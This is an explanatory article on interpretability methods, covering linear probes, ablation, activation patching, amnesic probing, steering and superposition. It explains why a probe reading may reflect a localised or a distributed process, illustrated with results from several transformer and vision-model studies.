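# How to Tell Whether an Activation or Probe Reading in a Neural Network Reflects a Localised or a Distributed Process

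## What an activation and a probe reading measure

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its basic data are activations, the numbers a network computes at intermediate points while it processes an input. Researchers inspect activations directly or train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations at one point to estimate some property, such as whether a text is toxic or whether a statement is true.

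An activation or probe reading is taken at one place in the network, but the process behind it may be located elsewhere or spread across many components. A thermometer in a hallway measures the temperature there, but it doesn't show which radiators in the house are on. Similarly, a single component may have produced a probe reading, a hundred components may each have added a little, or the signal may have arisen elsewhere and only passed through. Researchers describe such processes as localised or distributed, but these two words cover several questions with separate answers.

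### The parts of a transformer

Today's best-known language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token position. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that encodes little more than the token's identity. Each layer of the model then adds to it in turn.

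A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as reading the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, determining how much weight to give each, and writing what it gathers into the stream at the current position. The MLP multiplies the vector at a position by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. According to a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), heads mostly route and combine information, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve stored facts.

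The view of the residual stream as a shared channel goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing of its own. At any layer it is simply the embedding plus everything that components have added so far at that position:

h = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the residual stream, e is the embedding, and each c is the output of one head or one MLP layer. Qwen3-4B, one of three models that *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) analyses, has 36 layers with 32 heads each, so after the last layer h is the sum of 1,152 head outputs, 36 MLP outputs and the embedding.

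Whatever a component adds to h stays there unless another component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, clearing space by writing the negative of what they read. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read and write it, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns over all the coordinates, rather than for single meaningful numbers.

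One complication is normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component reads it. As Barez and colleagues explain, for any one input this is close to multiplying every term by the same factor. The terms therefore keep their proportions, so most analyses leave the step out of the notation.

### What a linear probe measures

The most common probe is linear. It computes a score

s = w·h + b

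where w is a list of weights as long as h, the product w·h multiplies each coordinate of h by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. If h were (2, −1, 3), w were (1, 0, 2) and b were −5, the score would be 2 + 0 + 6 − 5 = 3. With a threshold at zero, the probe would classify this activation as positive.

To obtain w and b, a researcher runs the model on texts with known labels, say toxic and harmless, and records h at a chosen layer and position. An optimiser then adjusts w and b, but not the model's own weights, until the toxic examples score high and the harmless ones low. The researcher therefore measures h but fits w and b, which depend on the choice of examples as well as on the network. The score is how far h extends along the direction w, shifted by b.

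*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this score from the probe's accuracy, which is easily confused with it. The score is for one prompt and one token position, while accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. Tracing a reading to its origin means finding what produced the score on a given prompt, which can remain unknown even when the probe is 95% accurate.

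High accuracy shows that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. The model may still not use the property, since later layers may never draw on that information. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, Palit and colleagues removed internal features that fed a toxicity score but not the prediction of the next token. The average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next token never changed. Removing the features that fed only the next token changed that token every time and left the score at 101.8. Explaining a probe score is therefore a different task from explaining an output. The separation was rougher for truthfulness, where removing the features that fed only the score also changed a quarter of the next tokens. One token is also a narrow measure of behaviour, since a property might influence only what the model writes later.

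Some probes read many token positions at once. The attention probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) pass each activation through a small network, compute a value at every position, and take a weighted average of these values, with weights that depend on the activations. The reading therefore doesn't come from a single position. Because of the small network, it also doesn't split neatly into one part per component of the model, as a linear score does.

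### Ablation and activation patching

A probe only observes. To learn what a component does, researchers interfere with it while the model runs.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and then runs the rest of the computation. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If ablating one attention head makes "Paris" much less likely, that head contributed to the answer. If the probability doesn't change, the head may still have contributed, because another component may supply the same information.

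Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different input. In an example from Zhang and Nanda (2023), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores its activations, runs it on "The Colosseum is in", and then repeats the Colosseum run with one component's output replaced by the stored version. If the model now answers "Paris", the replacement output carried information that matters for the answer. The researcher can also patch in the opposite direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the first direction shows which activations restore a behaviour, while the second shows which ones break it.

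### Four questions in one

With these parts in place, "localised or distributed?" comes apart into questions about coding, writing, travel and use.

Coding concerns whether a property appears in a few neurons or only as a pattern over many. Networks often store more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons, which researchers call superposition. Writing concerns how many components put the property into the residual stream. Travel concerns whether the signal stays at the layer and position where it first appeared or attention heads carry it to other tokens. Use concerns how many later components depend on it. Many components can read a signal that only one component wrote. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that directions that dispose a model to say a particular word serve as a broadcast format that many parts of the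 network read.

The same process can be distributed at one stage and localised at another. In an invented example, a model is given a hotel review and has to predict whether the guest would come back. At the last token of the review, one direction in the residual stream represents dissatisfaction. Twenty heads in layers 8 to 12 each add 0.3 along that direction, which brings the probe score to 6. In layer 18, a single head reads the direction and makes the answer "no" more likely.

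One direction holds the whole property, so the coding is as compact as it could be, although that direction may have a nonzero weight on every coordinate. The writing is distributed. The signal does not travel, and only one head, in layer 18, uses it. Suppose one researcher ablates the writers one at a time. If the other heads' outputs don't change, the score drops from 6 to 5.7 each time, the answer barely moves, and the researcher reports a distributed process. A colleague ablates the head in layer 18, sees the answer fail while the probe score at layer 12 stays the same, and reports a localised process. Both findings are correct because they address different questions, how the signal is written and how it is used.

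Real models produce such mixtures. Gao and Gao gave three models, each with three to four billion parameters, a dozen short sentences followed by invented labels, and then a new sentence to label. Unpleasant experiences were labelled "bar" and pleasant ones "foo". The models store each sentence's class at the label token that follows it, and one direction per task is enough to encode that class. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class, and none accounts for more than 5% of the effect. Ablating six of these heads did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers. About ninety heads in the upper layers, acting at the position where the answer is due, then read the stored classes.

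The same label tokens also hold the identity of the label, "foo" or "bar", and this signal was far more concentrated. In Qwen3-4B, three groups of heads out of 72 accounted for about half of its effect. So the number of components that matter can differ between two signals at the same token, even in the same model and task.

Gao and Gao also offer an explanation for the large number of reader heads. A single reader head already distinguishes the two classes in its attention pattern, but it directly moves the answer by at most 0.2 nats (a unit of log-probability), so an answer with a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven of them. A probe on one such head could therefore perform very well and suggest a localised process, even though the behaviour depends on the combined effect of many heads. The experiments cover short classification prompts in fairly small models, so it is unclear how far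 this generalises.

### Why the same score can have different origins

The ambiguity follows from the arithmetic. Putting the sum for h into the formula for the score gives

s = b + w·e + w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ

so each component makes its own contribution w·c to the score, and the probe returns only the total. A score of 6 (taking b and the embedding's share as zero) may come from one head that contributes 6. It may come from twenty heads that contribute 0.3 each, or from one that contributes 10 and another that takes away 4. A better probe does not help, because the different histories can lead to the very same h, and any function of h then gives the same result. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, make this point in a survey of methods for measuring a model's uncertainty. They distinguish methods that observe the updates of individual components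 from methods that observe the hidden state, and since the state is the sum of the updates, the updates carry more information.

One remedy is to record every c separately and compute its contribution. For a linear probe this is straightforward and exact, but the contributions may not show where the signal was computed. A head with a large contribution may have copied the signal from another token, where something else computed it. A component in layer 3 may have written what a probe detects in layer 30, so the signal may not originate in the layer with the clearest reading.

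A component can make a large contribution without being important to the task. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traced which components contributed to a model's answers on a task whose mechanism was already known. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, including matched prompts without the task, as if they added a constant to everything. Only comparing the two sets of prompts revealed this, because the credit of the components that mattered for the task fell sharply when the task was absent.

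*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* adds an objection to reading too much into the sum. The sum correctly describes what happened in one run, but every component computes its output from the stream below it, mostly in a nonlinear way, so removing one term also changes the later terms, by amounts that the original sum does not reveal. Removing a head that contributed 0.3 may lower the score by 0.3, by much more, or hardly at all. Even a network without a residual stream could be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight one on the last layer and zero on the others, so additivity alone shows little about the network. The objection seems right, and it is why an account of contributions needs support from interventions.

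### What depends on the answer

The best place for a probe to read a signal may be a poor place to change it. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao swapped one example sentence for a sentence of the other class, which shifted the answer by 0.23 nats. They then patched what later heads read from the label tokens, one block of layers at a time. Patching layers 7–13 reproduced 0.15 nats of the shift, as did patching layers 14–20 (effects of separate patches need not add up to the whole), while layers 0–6 and 21–27 reproduced only 0.02 and 0.04. In the early layers the class has not yet reached the label token, and by the late layers the heads that use it have already read it. A probe in layer 25 might well still detect the class, because information stays in the residual stream until something cancels it, but an edit there would have almost no effect on the answer.

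Editing also goes wrong when the writing is distributed but the editor assumes it is localised. In the experiment above, deleting the six identified writers would have worked no better than deleting six random heads. Barez and colleagues warn that confirming a mechanism through interventions does not guarantee control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate for a removed one.

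The phrase "toxicity module" implies that some identifiable part of a model computes toxicity and that the rest of the network relies on that part for it. An accurate probe supports neither claim. It shows only that toxicity is decodable where the probe was trained. Successful steering is not enough to establish these claims either. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that pushes models towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues point out that refusal may have other representations, in other layers and components, that nobody has found yet.

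## Checking what a probe reads and whether the model uses it

Tracing a probe reading to its origin is wasted effort if the probe doesn't detect the property it is named after. For example, a toxicity probe may detect swear words instead. Even a probe that detects the right property may pick up information that the model never uses, in which case the origin of the reading doesn't explain the model's behaviour. Researchers can expose a faulty probe by changing its data and labels, but they have to change the model's activations to learn whether the model uses the information.

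### Shortcuts in the data

If the toxic examples come from a web forum and the harmless ones from an encyclopedia, a probe can separate them by style alone. Testing on held-out examples from the same two sources won't expose this, because they differ in style too. The test data should therefore come from a different distribution, such as polite threats and friendly messages full of swearing. If accuracy falls to chance on that data, the probe relied on style.

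In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut of this kind in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. They gave it walking puzzles, which describe a route and ask whether the walker ends up at the starting point, and logic puzzles, which ask for the value of an expression. A probe distinguished the two kinds of puzzle with 100% accuracy in all 32 layers. They attributed this to vocabulary, since words like "left" and "forward" appear in the walking puzzles and words like "True" and "and" in the logic puzzles.

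They then trained probes on the walking puzzles alone to predict whether the walk ended ahead of or behind the starting point. At layer 5 the probes were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. This is better evidence of spatial information than the earlier, higher accuracy, because the result can no longer come from differences between the two tasks. It might still come from a count of words like "backward".

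When a probe accurately predicts a model's final answer partway through its written reasoning, the model may only be about to write that answer's name. Researchers sometimes take such accuracy as a sign that the model has already decided. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separated the two possibilities by testing probes just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, in puzzles that it went on to solve. A probe for the candidate about to be named was right 97% of the time (chance was 23%). At the same positions, a probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time (chance was 19%).

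The result did not hold everywhere. In Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice exam questions, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next mention beat its own by only 23. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed, so we can't tell which difference reversed the order. The check requires only a second probe, trained at the same positions on the rival explanation.

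### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising. If the activations identify each word, a probe with enough parameters can learn a label for every word, even if the model represents nothing about the property being probed.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over, and with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, which the word then keeps wherever it appears. Nothing in English connects a word to its random tag, so a probe can do well only by recognising the word and memorising the tag. They then computed

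selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Accuracy on real tags alone would slightly favour the larger probe, even though it did nearly as well on random ones. With its hidden layer cut to 10 units, it reached 97.2% on real tags and 80.6% on random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

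*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while its random tag never changes. The control task therefore rewards memorisation in a way that real language doesn't. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that elicits the property through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels is due to the probe alone. That seems fair, since a probe can memorise labels only if the activations make the words easy to identify.

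One alternative is to measure how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations. A probe that has to memorise a lot of detail then scores badly even if it is accurate. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), this measure doesn't depend on finding the right probe settings.

Another approach is to design the control around the most likely shortcut, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), where probes predict whether patching in a particular state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the result. They compared the probes by AUROC, the chance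 that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). All 50 real probes at the layers in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect something besides position.

The opposite error is to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that the information is missing. To guard against this, Han and colleagues added an artificial final-answer signal to the activations and retrained the probe. With the signal at a tenth of its full strength, accuracy rose from 22% to 32%, so the probe could detect signals of that form. The model could still encode its answer in some other form.

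### Amnesic probing

None of these checks shows whether the model uses what the probe detects. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this in *Amnesic Probing*. They reasoned that if a model needs a property, deleting it from the activations should make the model's predictions worse. They tested BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides.

To delete a property, they trained a linear probe for it and removed the probe's direction from every activation. For a direction w of length one, this means replacing h with

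h′ = h − (w·h)w

after which w·h′ is zero. Other directions may still reveal the property, so they trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest class. The rest of the model then predicted words from the reduced activations. For comparison, the researchers removed the same number of random directions.

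The table gives their results for words that BERT could see in its input. The intact model predicted 94% of these correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removing the property (%) | Words correct after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
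| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Part of speech clearly matters, because deleting it did far more damage than deleting random directions. The figure for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves almost nothing, and random removal did nearly as much damage.

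Probes found phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, yet deleting this information did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using it in earlier layers, so the result shows only that the computation after the removal doesn't need it. The result was different when BERT had to predict hidden words. Deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%, both slightly larger drops than random removal caused.

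Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six cases are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property. The method also deletes only what a linear probe can find, so a property stored in some other form would remain.

### Why accuracy by layer does not locate an origin

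Researchers often train one probe per layer and plot the accuracies. The peak of the curve, or the point where it first rises, does not necessarily show where the model computes the property.

Higher probe accuracy on one layer does not necessarily mean that the layer represents a property better. In ELMo, a linear probe for part of speech scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but Hewitt and Liang found that its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

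In a transformer, probe accuracy can also stay high long after the model last uses the information, because the residual stream retains it. A sudden rise may mean only that an attention head has copied the property from another token, or that the model has converted existing information into a form that a linear probe can read. An early peak may reflect surface cues. In eight of the ten models Zhang and colleagues tested, their probes for the end of the walk were most accurate at the first layer, where a model is unlikely to have already computed a whole route.

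Chameleon-7B is the extreme case, because its curve for telling the two kinds of puzzle apart was flat at 100% and so didn't single out any layer. A causal test on the same model gave a much more localised result. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of Chameleon's image tokens from that of its text tokens, then removed this direction from the residual stream at one layer at a time while the model solved text-only puzzles. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the walking puzzles by 27.6 percentage points, from 42.0%, and raised accuracy on the logic puzzles by 5.6 points. Accuracy on the walking puzzles fell by about 21 points with removal at layer 6 or 7 and by no more than 6 points at layers 0 to 4. Removal at layer 20 did not lower it.

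This comparison is limited because the probe distinguished two tasks, whereas the removed direction distinguishes text from images. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the information behind the probe's perfect score was unused at layer 20. The walking puzzles also have yes-or-no answers, and 42% is below chance, so a drop to about 14% may include many unusable answers as well as wrong ones. General confusion is unlikely to explain the drop, however, because performance on the logic puzzles did not fall and none of 101 random directions had a comparable effect.

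The result also does not show that layer 5 computes the signal. Removing the direction before layer 5 may have little effect because later components write it again, and removing it at layer 20 may come too late, as the late patches did in Gao and Gao's experiment.

### Counting objects in images

A cleaner comparison probes and changes the same activations. Huang and Chang (2025) did this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with a 12-layer vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They fine-tuned it to count squares and rectangles in simple synthetic images. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the whole image, and the model computes its answer from this token.

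In one experiment, the researchers used two images, one with objects A and B and one with only A, which looked the same in both. They recorded the activation at A's patch in the two-object image and inserted it at the same place while the model processed the one-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. So the token for A contained information about the rest of the image, even though a linear probe recovered the count from object tokens only poorly at those layers.

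In the final layers, by contrast, probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probe accuracy on the CLS token passed 90% in the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang offer a preliminary explanation. An object token can affect the answer only until attention has moved its information to CLS. By the final layers this transfer is over, and the token contains an accurate count that the model no longer uses. When the researchers replace CLS in a middle layer, later layers can still add the count from the image being processed, which may override the replacement.

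The probe's weak results in the middle layers may reflect the difficulty of its task. It had to identify the exact count, from 1 to 10, whereas the swap only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. A rough signal for "more objects" in a token would be enough for the swap but not for the probe. In tests with more objects, a token from an image with three objects raised the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3, which fits this explanation. These results come from one small model and 20 pairs of images, though the effects were consistent across the pairs.

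### Taking a truth probe apart

Some parts of a single probe direction may affect the model's behaviour while others affect little except the probe score. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for such a split in the open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave it factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and had it reply "True" or "False". Their probe uses the residual stream at layer 20 on the last prompt token, and it separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98).

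They began by breaking the activation into parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called sparse features, from a large fixed stock, in this case 16,384:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here each d is the direction of one feature, and f is how strongly that feature is active on the current input. Multiplying by the probe's weights w splits the probe score in the same way, apart from its constant:

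w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

The researchers ranked the features by the size of w·d, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by output sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change in f would shift the balance between "True" and "False" in the model's output, averaged over many statements. The two rankings had little in common, with only 12 features in the top 100 of both, although chance would give fewer than one.

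They then ablated three equal-sized groups of features by subtracting each feature's f·d from the activation. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" throughout. The probe score, however, changed more when the probe-only features were removed (24%) than when the shared ones were (5%).

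The order of the groups stayed the same when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, but the gap narrowed. The shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

The probe's direction does influence the model's answers, since removing the whole direction flipped 18% of them. Much of the mismatch seems to come from ranking features by w·d, which ignores how active they are. A feature with w·d = 5 that is never active adds nothing to the score, while one with w·d = 1 and an activity of 8 adds 8. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 features that contributed most to the score, 17.6% of answers flipped, compared with 6.1% for the top 16 by w·d and 5.4% for the top 16 by sensitivity. The 12% overlap therefore compares two rough measures of importance, and the ablations are stronger evidence.

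Probes with similar accuracy can rely on different features. The researchers also trained ordinary logistic-regression probes on this task, with different penalties on large weights. All were at least 98% accurate on their training data, but the most strongly penalised probe shared only about four of its top 30 features with the unpenalised one. The researchers therefore based their main analysis on a truth direction that doesn't require choosing a penalty strength.

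The experiment covers one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. The autoencoder's reconstructions have an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original activations (1 would mean the same direction), so its features may miss part of the probe score or part of what the model uses. The ablations did not make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, they changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so the shared features push the answer towards "True" whether or not that is correct.

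### What a failed steering test shows

Another common test of use is steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) applied this test to six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun took eight public copies of each model from different stages of its training, trained probes on four kinds of short task, and added each probe's direction to the activations.

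The probes were nearly perfect from the earliest checkpoints, taken at step 1,000 of 143,000, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 for every model. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer score rose from 0.524 to 0.909 by the end of training. Compared with random directions of the same length, steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. It pushed the answer the wrong way in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and the right way in one, but that effect was gone by the next checkpoint.

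Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The claim that they become readable early is well supported, although a probe that succeeds on a barely trained model may be reading the wording of the prompts. The data don't establish that they later become causal, because steering was not reliably effective at any stage. With 48 comparisons, about two would cross the threshold by chance. The test was also insensitive in large models, since the biggest effect anywhere was 0.016 on the answer score and the noise level in the two largest models was about 0.03. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction.

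Steering can fail even when the model depends on the information. A probe's weights are trained to separate examples, and later components may not respond to a direction that does this well. The steering may also be too weak, or so strong that it creates activations unlike any the model normally produces. Another copy of the information may also keep the behaviour unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing its text-versus-image direction at layer 8 lowered accuracy on puzzles about coloured objects by 75.7 percentage points, from 82.2%. Steering the model by adding more of that direction at the same layer changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. A researcher who had tried only steering would have wrongly concluded that the direction didn't matter. Zhang and colleagues suspect that adding more makes no difference because the model already uses the signal about as fully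 as it can.

Han and colleagues saw a similar contrast in Qwen3.5-4B. Steering at layer 20 in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another candidate changed the next token in only 20 of 400 cases. When they instead replaced the entire layer-20 activation with one from just before the model named a different candidate, the model named that candidate next in 70% of cases. Using an activation from a random position had this effect in 9%.

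Replacing the full activation is a coarse test, since the activation just before a name must contain whatever the model needs to write that name. Its success shows that the information passes through layer 20 at that token, but not that it lies along the probe's direction. Han and colleagues draw no conclusion from the failed steering, because the method had already failed a check they set in advance. They applied it at the point where the model writes its final answer, where a working method should have had an effect, and it changed none of 400 answers.

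## Testing whether a property is coded by few units or many

Replacing a whole activation can show that a property passes through a layer, but not how the layer's units represent it. A unit here is either one coordinate of the residual stream or one neuron inside an MLP. To find out how many units represent a property, researchers examine a probe's weights, train probes on only a few units, or test how far they can simplify a block's output before the model gets worse. All of these methods can give answers that reflect the choice of coordinates or the fitting procedure instead of the network.

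### Local and distributed codes

The terms "local" and "distributed" come from connectionism, the study of the mind through artificial neural networks. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes a local code, in which each thing has its own unit, from a distributed code, in which each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many things.

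Three units that can each be on or off can represent three animals with a local code, or up to eight with a distributed code. However, the distributed code becomes ambiguous when two animals appear together. If 100 means "cat", 010 means "dog" and 110 means "horse", a cat next to a dog produces the same pattern as a horse.

The definition combines how many units represent one thing with how many things one unit represents, and these can vary independently. For example, fifty units might all respond only to toxicity, or a single unit might carry all the information about toxicity and also respond to French text and prime numbers.

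Bowers (2009) revived the case for local codes by arguing that they explain recordings from single brain cells better than distributed codes do, because some cells respond to very few of the objects or faces that experimenters show. Plaut and McClelland replied that he had considered too narrow a range of distributed codes, and that it is hard to specify, on his account, what a single unit means. The same difficulty arises in language models. A neuron that fires on 40 toxic sentences and on none of 400 harmless ones may still respond to something that those 440 sentences don't contain.

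Superposition makes such neurons likely, because features then share neurons. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share them if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

When only the first feature is active, a readout along its direction gives 1. When only the second is active, the same readout gives −0.5. A nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero removes this interference. When both are active, the readout for each gives 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement works well as long as the features are rarely active together.

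In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained small networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Each feature had its own direction but no coordinate to itself, so the code was distributed over coordinates even though a linear probe could read each feature along a single direction.

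### The count depends on the coordinates

A feature that lies along (1, 0) has one nonzero coordinate. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns it into (0.71, 0.71), which has two. Such a rotation of the residual stream need not change the model's behaviour.

A common measure of spread is the participation ratio, which estimates how many coordinates share the weight of a direction:

PR = (w₁² + w₂² + …)² / (w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + …)

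The ratio is 1 if all the weight is on one coordinate, and k if the weight is spread equally over k coordinates. For weights (1, 0) the ratio is 1/1 = 1, and for (0.71, 0.71) it is 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2. Rotating the weights and the activation together can change the ratio, but it doesn't change the probe score. With weights (1, 0), the activation (3, 1) gets a score of 3. After the rotation, the activation is (1.41, 2.83), the weights are (0.71, 0.71), and the score is 1 + 2 = 3.

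The participation ratio also needs a baseline. A random direction in d dimensions has a ratio of about d/3, so a direction unrelated to the coordinates of a 3,000-dimensional residual stream would have a ratio of about 1,000. Measuring that ratio for a property's direction therefore isn't evidence that the model has learned to spread the property across many coordinates.

Rescaling the activations can also change the participation ratio of a probe's weights. Many researchers standardise activations before training a probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. If the second of two coordinates has ten times the standard deviation of the first, the raw weights (1, 0.1) and the standardised weights (1, 1) describe the same probe, but their participation ratios are 1.02 and 2.

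Counting units is more meaningful for MLP neurons than for coordinates of the residual stream. The nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would generally change what the network computes. If a property depends on three MLP neurons, that is a fact about the network, whereas three residual stream coordinates may stand out mostly because of the choice of axes.

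The count also changes when the units are sparse features. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues decomposed is one direction in the residual stream, but its score depends on many features in their sparse autoencoder. A larger autoencoder might divide the score differently. A claim that a property is "coded by few units" is therefore incomplete unless the type of unit is specified.

### Why probe weights are not a map of the signal

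Even in suitable coordinates, a large weight doesn't mean that a unit carries the property. This mistake was common in brain imaging, where researchers trained linear classifiers on many recording channels and treated the weights as a map of the brain process. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the error with two channels:

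x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Here s is the signal of interest and d is a disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The best readout is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly with weights (1, −1). Channel 2 contains no signal, but it gets as much weight as channel 1 because it cancels the disturbance. In a language model, the disturbance could be the topic or length of the text, or anything else that varies with the coordinates the probe uses.

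The correction is to ask how much each channel varies with the probe's output:

a = Σw / Var(w·x)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Each entry of a is the covariance between one channel and the probe's output, divided by the variance of that output. If s and d are independent, with variances 1 and 4, then x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights gives

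Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0)

and the probe's output has variance 1, so a = (1, 0). The result correctly places the signal in channel 1 alone. Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, because it extracts the signal, and a a pattern, because it shows where the signal appears.

The misleading weight can even be the largest one. In their second example, the two classes differ only in channel 1, so the pattern is again (1, 0), but the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and channel 2 alone has almost none (0.04). The best classifier reaches 0.92 by giving channel 2, which has no class information, twice the weight of channel 1.

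The researchers also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and a known true pattern. The weights of an ordinary logistic classifier correlated with that pattern at only 0.44. Penalising large weights raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, while the corrected patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. The false weights on channels that held only the distractor were also highly stable across the simulations, so finding the same large weights in every repetition does not rule out this error.

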